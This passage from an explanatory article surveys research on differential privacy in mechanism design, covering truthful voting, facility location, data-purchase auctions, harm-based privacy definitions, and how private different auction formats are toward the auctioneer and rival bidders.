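Suppose the town also publishes the noisy lead because other agencies might find it useful. The procedure is still ε-differentially private and still truthful in the usual sense, because publishing the number doesn't affect which site is chosen. But the number almost always shifts an observer's odds on Alice's vote by the full factor of e^0.1, up or down. Suppose Alice would pay 10 cents to avoid that shift, and can avoid it by voting for North whatever she prefers. Then even if she prefers South, she should vote for North unless having the clinic at South is worth more than about $45,000 to her.

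Xiao's example is a facility on a line, such as a hospital on a long road. The mechanism rounds residents' addresses to a grid, adds noise to the number at each point, and builds at the median of the noisy counts. The noise acts like imaginary residents, and nobody can pull a median closer by misreporting, so the mechanism is truthful. If everyone else lives at one end of the road, a resident's gain from reporting honestly shrinks exponentially as the number of residents grows. But each resident loses an amount of privacy of order ε when the noisy counts are published, however many residents there are. With enough residents, this loss outweighs the gain, so each would do better to report a fixed address regardless of where she lives.

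Xiao considers this a realistic danger, since agencies often collect data for one decision and then publish more than the decision. The problem also extends beyond noisy counts. Any summary that accurately answers a rich enough set of counting questions must cause someone to lose substantial privacy, on either the actual data or a similar data set.

### Can a lie protect privacy?

Xiao's argument assumes that a report unrelated to the truth does not harm a person's privacy. An early version of the paper measured the harm as v times the mutual information between her preference and the outcome, where v is how much she cares about privacy. Mutual information is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

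Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky (2011), in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*, object to this measure with an example. A friend asks Bob whether he wants his sandwich on rye or wholewheat, and Bob is equally likely to prefer either. By this measure, an honest answer reveals one bit. If Bob flips a coin instead, he reveals nothing, but gets the wrong bread half the time. The friend hears "rye" half the time either way, so the friend cannot tell which strategy Bob used. A friend who assumes that Bob is honest will reach the same conclusion in both cases.

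Xiao later replaced mutual information with a measure based on differential privacy, but kept the assumption that a report unrelated to the truth does the participant no harm. Whether that is reasonable depends on what people mind. A vote that reveals nothing about the truth protects Alice if she minds others knowing it. If she minds what others believe about her, such a vote helps only if she would rather they thought she supported North. In the clinic example she might lie for either reason, because her vote affects the published number far more often than it affects the choice of site.

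### Rewarding honesty directly

Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky assume only that a person's privacy cost is at most v × ε. The true cost may be much lower, since ε bounds the privacy loss for the worst outcome on the worst profile. But it may be close to v × ε even in a lopsided vote, where a voter's ballot hardly affects the result, so the mechanism has to give her some other reason to be honest.

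The first example is a poll to find the most popular of several magazines. Each reader names a favourite and receives a copy of it, and the publisher announces a winner chosen by the exponential mechanism. A reader who lies gets a magazine she likes less. If that magazine is worth at least $2 less to her than her favourite and ε is 0.1, any such reader whose v is below $20 does best to answer honestly.

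If v has no upper limit, no ε is small enough to keep every reader truthful, so the mechanism sets a threshold and doesn't try to keep readers above it truthful. Those readers may lie, but their votes still get ε-differential privacy, and so does the fact that their v is high. With five magazines and ε = 0.1, the announced winner is at most 120 readers behind the true favourite with 99% probability. If 50 readers are above the threshold, that limit rises to 220, because each of them could move a vote from one magazine to another, changing the gap between them by two.

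This becomes less of a problem in large populations. If v has finite variance, the threshold can grow in proportion to n^(1/3), where n is the number of people, while only about n^(1/3) people exceed it, ignoring constants.

The same approach works for other decisions if the mechanism can sometimes hold people to their reports, as in the earlier example of assigning families to schools. There, the city ignored the reports with probability q and drew sites at random, and a lie then cost at least c on average. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1, honesty is best for everyone with v up to v_max if

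q × c ≥ (v_max + 4) × ε.

For a v_max of 10, q must be 3.5 times as large as for people who don't mind exposure at all.

The model assumes that nobody else sees a participant's reward. In the poll, even the publisher must not find out which magazine a reader receives, so delivery would have to be cryptographic. A subscription that arrives by post would reveal far more than the poll's result does.

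### Elections for voters who value privacy

Chen, Chong and colleagues (2011), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, make a stronger assumption that allows ordinary elections. They let the cost depend on the outcome that actually occurs. If every report a person could have made would have led to that outcome with about the same probability, the outcome reveals little about her and must cost her little. Formally, her gain or loss from what an outcome reveals is at most

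F(the largest ratio between that outcome's probabilities under two of her possible reports),

where F can be any function that approaches zero as the ratio approaches 1. One possibility is v times the logarithm of the ratio, which never exceeds v × ε under ε-differential privacy. The model also allows for people who enjoy some kinds of exposure, for example because it is flattering.

Their election has two candidates and uses the same kind of noise as the clinic vote, but officials announce only the winner. (The noise in the paper's formula is half as wide, so it guarantees 2ε instead of ε.) Let g be how much more a voter values a win for her preferred candidate than a win for the other. Chen and colleagues prove that she does best by voting honestly if

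g ≥ 2 × F(e^ε).

With the noise and everyone else's votes fixed, a voter's lie that would not change the winner has no effect on the outcome or on what observers infer from it. If the lie would change the winner, she loses g, while the resulting change in what observers believe is worth at most 2 × F(e^ε) to her. So she should vote honestly whatever the noise is. By the same argument, she does better to vote than to stay at home.

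In the clinic vote, suppose Alice's v is $1 and the town announces only the site. Voting honestly is then best for her if having the clinic at South is worth at least 20 cents to her. When the town also published the lead, the threshold was $45,000. Her vote is still very unlikely to change the site, but it is now just as unlikely to affect what anyone learns about her.

The condition doesn't depend on the number of voters. If every voter has a g of at least $10 and a v of at most $20, an ε of 0.25 makes honest voting each voter's best choice. At that ε, a candidate who leads by 32 votes wins at least 99% of the time.

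Electorate size does affect welfare. At a fixed ε, voters' total privacy costs can grow in proportion to the number of voters, n. Chen and colleagues suggest setting ε to 1/√n, which makes both the privacy costs and the losses from choosing the wrong candidate negligible per voter as n grows. With a million voters, ε would be 0.001 and a reliable win would require a lead of about 7,800 votes, or 0.8% of the total.

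Chen and colleagues also give truthful mechanisms for two other problems. The first places a facility, such as a bus stop, at one of a fixed set of sites. It requires that moving the facility one site further from a person always lowers that person's utility by at least 2 × F(e^ε). The second is a noisy version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which uses payments. It publishes the winning option and how far behind the close runners-up were, so participants can calculate their own payments.

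The version with payments is much more demanding. With three options, values in whole dollars up to $10 and a v of $1, it requires an ε of about 0.008, which gives the noise on each option's total value a scale of about $3,800. The mechanism is also truthful only on average, so it relies on people accepting a small risk that their privacy loss will exceed their benefit.

### Buying data

People care about the result of an election, but a survey may have to pay them to take part. In *Selling Privacy at Auction*, Ghosh and Roth (2011) study how a buyer can estimate how many people have some condition when each person bears a cost of v × ε for the use of her data, where ε is the privacy loss and v is her cost per unit of that loss. The buyer can check the data itself, for instance against medical records, so people can lie only about v.

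Suppose the buyer wants data from 900 of 1,000 people at ε = 0.02. Everyone states her v, and the buyer chooses the 900 people with the lowest values. If the lowest v among the other 100 is $200, the buyer pays each seller 0.02 × $200 = $4, or $3,600 in total. A seller's payment doesn't depend on the v she states, so nobody gains by exaggerating. Someone who understates her v to be chosen would receive less than she values the privacy she gives up.

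The buyer counts the sellers who have the condition, adds 50 to account for the 100 missing people, and then adds Laplace noise of scale 50. The missing people alone could make the estimate wrong by up to 50, so paying for a much larger ε would not improve the accuracy guarantee much.

Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky point out that this auction doesn't protect v, even though people with something to hide probably ask for more. A neighbour who learns that Alice would not sell for $4 may suspect that she has the condition, so compensation would also have to cover what she reveals by stating her price. Ghosh and Roth proved that if v has no upper limit and may be related to the data, no mechanism of this kind can compensate everyone and still produce a useful estimate.

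An accurate estimate has to depend on what people report. Suppose Alice's report can change the probabilities of the published results by a factor of e^0.001, and the buyer never pays more than $1,000. If her v is above $1 million, her privacy loss exceeds any possible payment. Naming a very high price doesn't prevent this loss, because that price is also a report. A mechanism that never leaves anyone worse off would have to ignore everyone's reports, so its estimate could not be accurate.

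*Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) shows that the impossibility doesn't depend on Ghosh and Roth's exact measure of cost. It still holds if the guarantee allows a small δ, or if the cost depends on the actual data instead of the worst case. The paper avoids the impossibility by assuming that people with the condition value privacy at least as much as they would without it. Its mechanisms make nobody who fits this assumption worse off, and are truthful for everyone whose v is not too large. The estimate is accurate if few people have a very large v.

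In *Take It or Leave It*, Ligett and Roth (2012) have the surveyor approach people at random and make each a fixed offer instead of asking for a price. This is closer to how real surveys work, but it requires a less demanding assumption about what people lose when they refuse.

The problem is easier if the owner of the data runs the auction, since she doesn't have to tell a buyer her privacy cost. *Selling Privacy in Blockchain Transactions* (Chionas, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who sells traders the right to execute her transaction. Traders pay more if a larger ε lets them see more of the transaction, but she loses more privacy. The best auction takes sealed bids for several levels of ε and accounts for her privacy cost at each. A simpler auction starts with a high price and a small ε, then lowers the price and raises ε until someone buys. With well-chosen steps, it guarantees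 63% of the best possible net benefit with one round and 95% with three. But the paper takes the cost of each ε as given and doesn't test whether people value privacy that way.

### Does ε measure what people mind?

A reasonable argument supports v × ε as an upper limit. Differential privacy limits the later consequences of Alice's report, as in the earlier example of her employer. If what people infer from the result will cost her an average of $500, changing her report can raise that average by at most $53 at ε = 0.1. On this view, v is roughly the size of the future harm that could depend on the result.

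This doesn't show that people's actual losses are proportional to ε, as Ghosh and Roth assume. The same ε can describe a mechanism that nearly always reveals something and one that almost never does, like the two versions of the clinic vote. ε also doesn't distinguish between the facts in a report, though Alice might care a lot about people knowing the first digits of her salary and not mind them knowing the last.

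Chen and colleagues raise further objections to their own model. A small change in an employer's beliefs might move a job applicant down one place and make her lose the job. They reply that she usually doesn't know where the cut-off is, so from her point of view the change only slightly raises her chance of rejection. Their model also omits what people reveal about each other, as in the earlier example of Alice's village. Some people may also dislike giving a particular answer because of how it makes them see themselves, even if nobody else finds out.

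*Persuasive Privacy* (Bon, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) defines privacy in terms of harm instead. The data holder first specifies how much harm each decision by an observer would cause, given the true data. The observer then sees the published result and makes the decision expected to cause the most harm. A mechanism is private if the result is very unlikely to increase the harm by more than a chosen limit. For example, a harm might occur only if the observer can name a range of at most $5,000 that contains Alice's salary. Pure differential privacy is a special case, but the framework can also assess rules that use no randomness. The difficulty is that someone must know how harmful each decision would be.

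### Private from whom?

People may also care who learns about them. In the central model of differential privacy, the trusted body still sees every report. Two other definitions concern what the organiser learns.

Eilat, Eliaz and Mu (2021) developed Bayesian privacy, which uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much a person's choices change the organiser's beliefs about her. Suppose a seller thinks a buyer is equally likely to value a product at any amount from $0 to $100. If the seller charges $50, the buyer's decision reveals which half of the range her value is in, and the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the seller offers several versions and the buyer's choice reveals which quarter of the range her value is in, the divergence is ln 4, or about 1.39. A limit on the divergence therefore restricts how finely a seller can sort customers.

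Haupt and Hitzig (2025) study contextual privacy, which allows the organiser to learn only what is necessary to determine the outcome. It is violated if the organiser can distinguish between two reports that would have led to the same result. This definition requires neither noise nor assumptions about how people are likely to report, but it gives no protection when the result depends on a person's report. For example, contextual privacy would let officials learn a vote that breaks a tie, because that vote is necessary to determine the outcome. Differential privacy would limit what anyone could learn about that vote, even from the announced winner.

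*Private From Whom?* (Gao and Tang, 2026) also considers what bidders learn about each other. Suppose three bidders would bid $90, $70 and $40. In a descending auction, the price falls until someone buys, while in an ascending auction it rises until only one bidder is left. Each bidder communicates only with the auctioneer and sees only her own result.

| Auction | What the auctioneer learns | What losing bidders learn about the winner |
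|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids, winner pays her own bid | All three bids | She bid more than they did |
| Descending price | The winning bid of $90, and that the others are lower | She bid $90 |
| Sealed bids, winner pays the second-highest bid | All three bids | She bid more than they did |
| Ascending price | The two losing bids, and that the winner would pay more than $70 | She would pay more than they would |

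Of the four auctions, only the sealed second-price auction is clearly less private than an alternative. An ascending auction reveals the same information to the bidders and less to the auctioneer. In both, the winner learns the second-highest bid from the price she pays. For each of the other three, an auction with the same winner and payments can reveal less to the bidders or the auctioneer only by revealing more to the other.

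This trade-off arises because an auctioneer who wants to avoid unnecessary questions has to use earlier answers to decide whom to ask next, so the questions reveal something about those answers. In a variant that Haupt and Hitzig proposed, two bidders compete until one drops out, and the next bidder can then join at the current price. If the $90 and $70 bidders go first, the third bidder, who would have paid $40, declines to join at $70. The auctioneer never learns about the $40, but the third bidder learns that someone else was willing to pay about $70.

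Gao and Tang's results cover auctions without randomness, cryptography or a trusted go-between. Secure computation could hide the bids from the auctioneer and the other bidders, who would learn only what the result reveals. Without it, the better choice depends on what happens after the auction. A company bidding for a single contract may worry most about showing rivals how good its technology is. In repeated auctions for online advertising, bidders may worry more about the auctioneer using their bids to set higher minimum prices next time.
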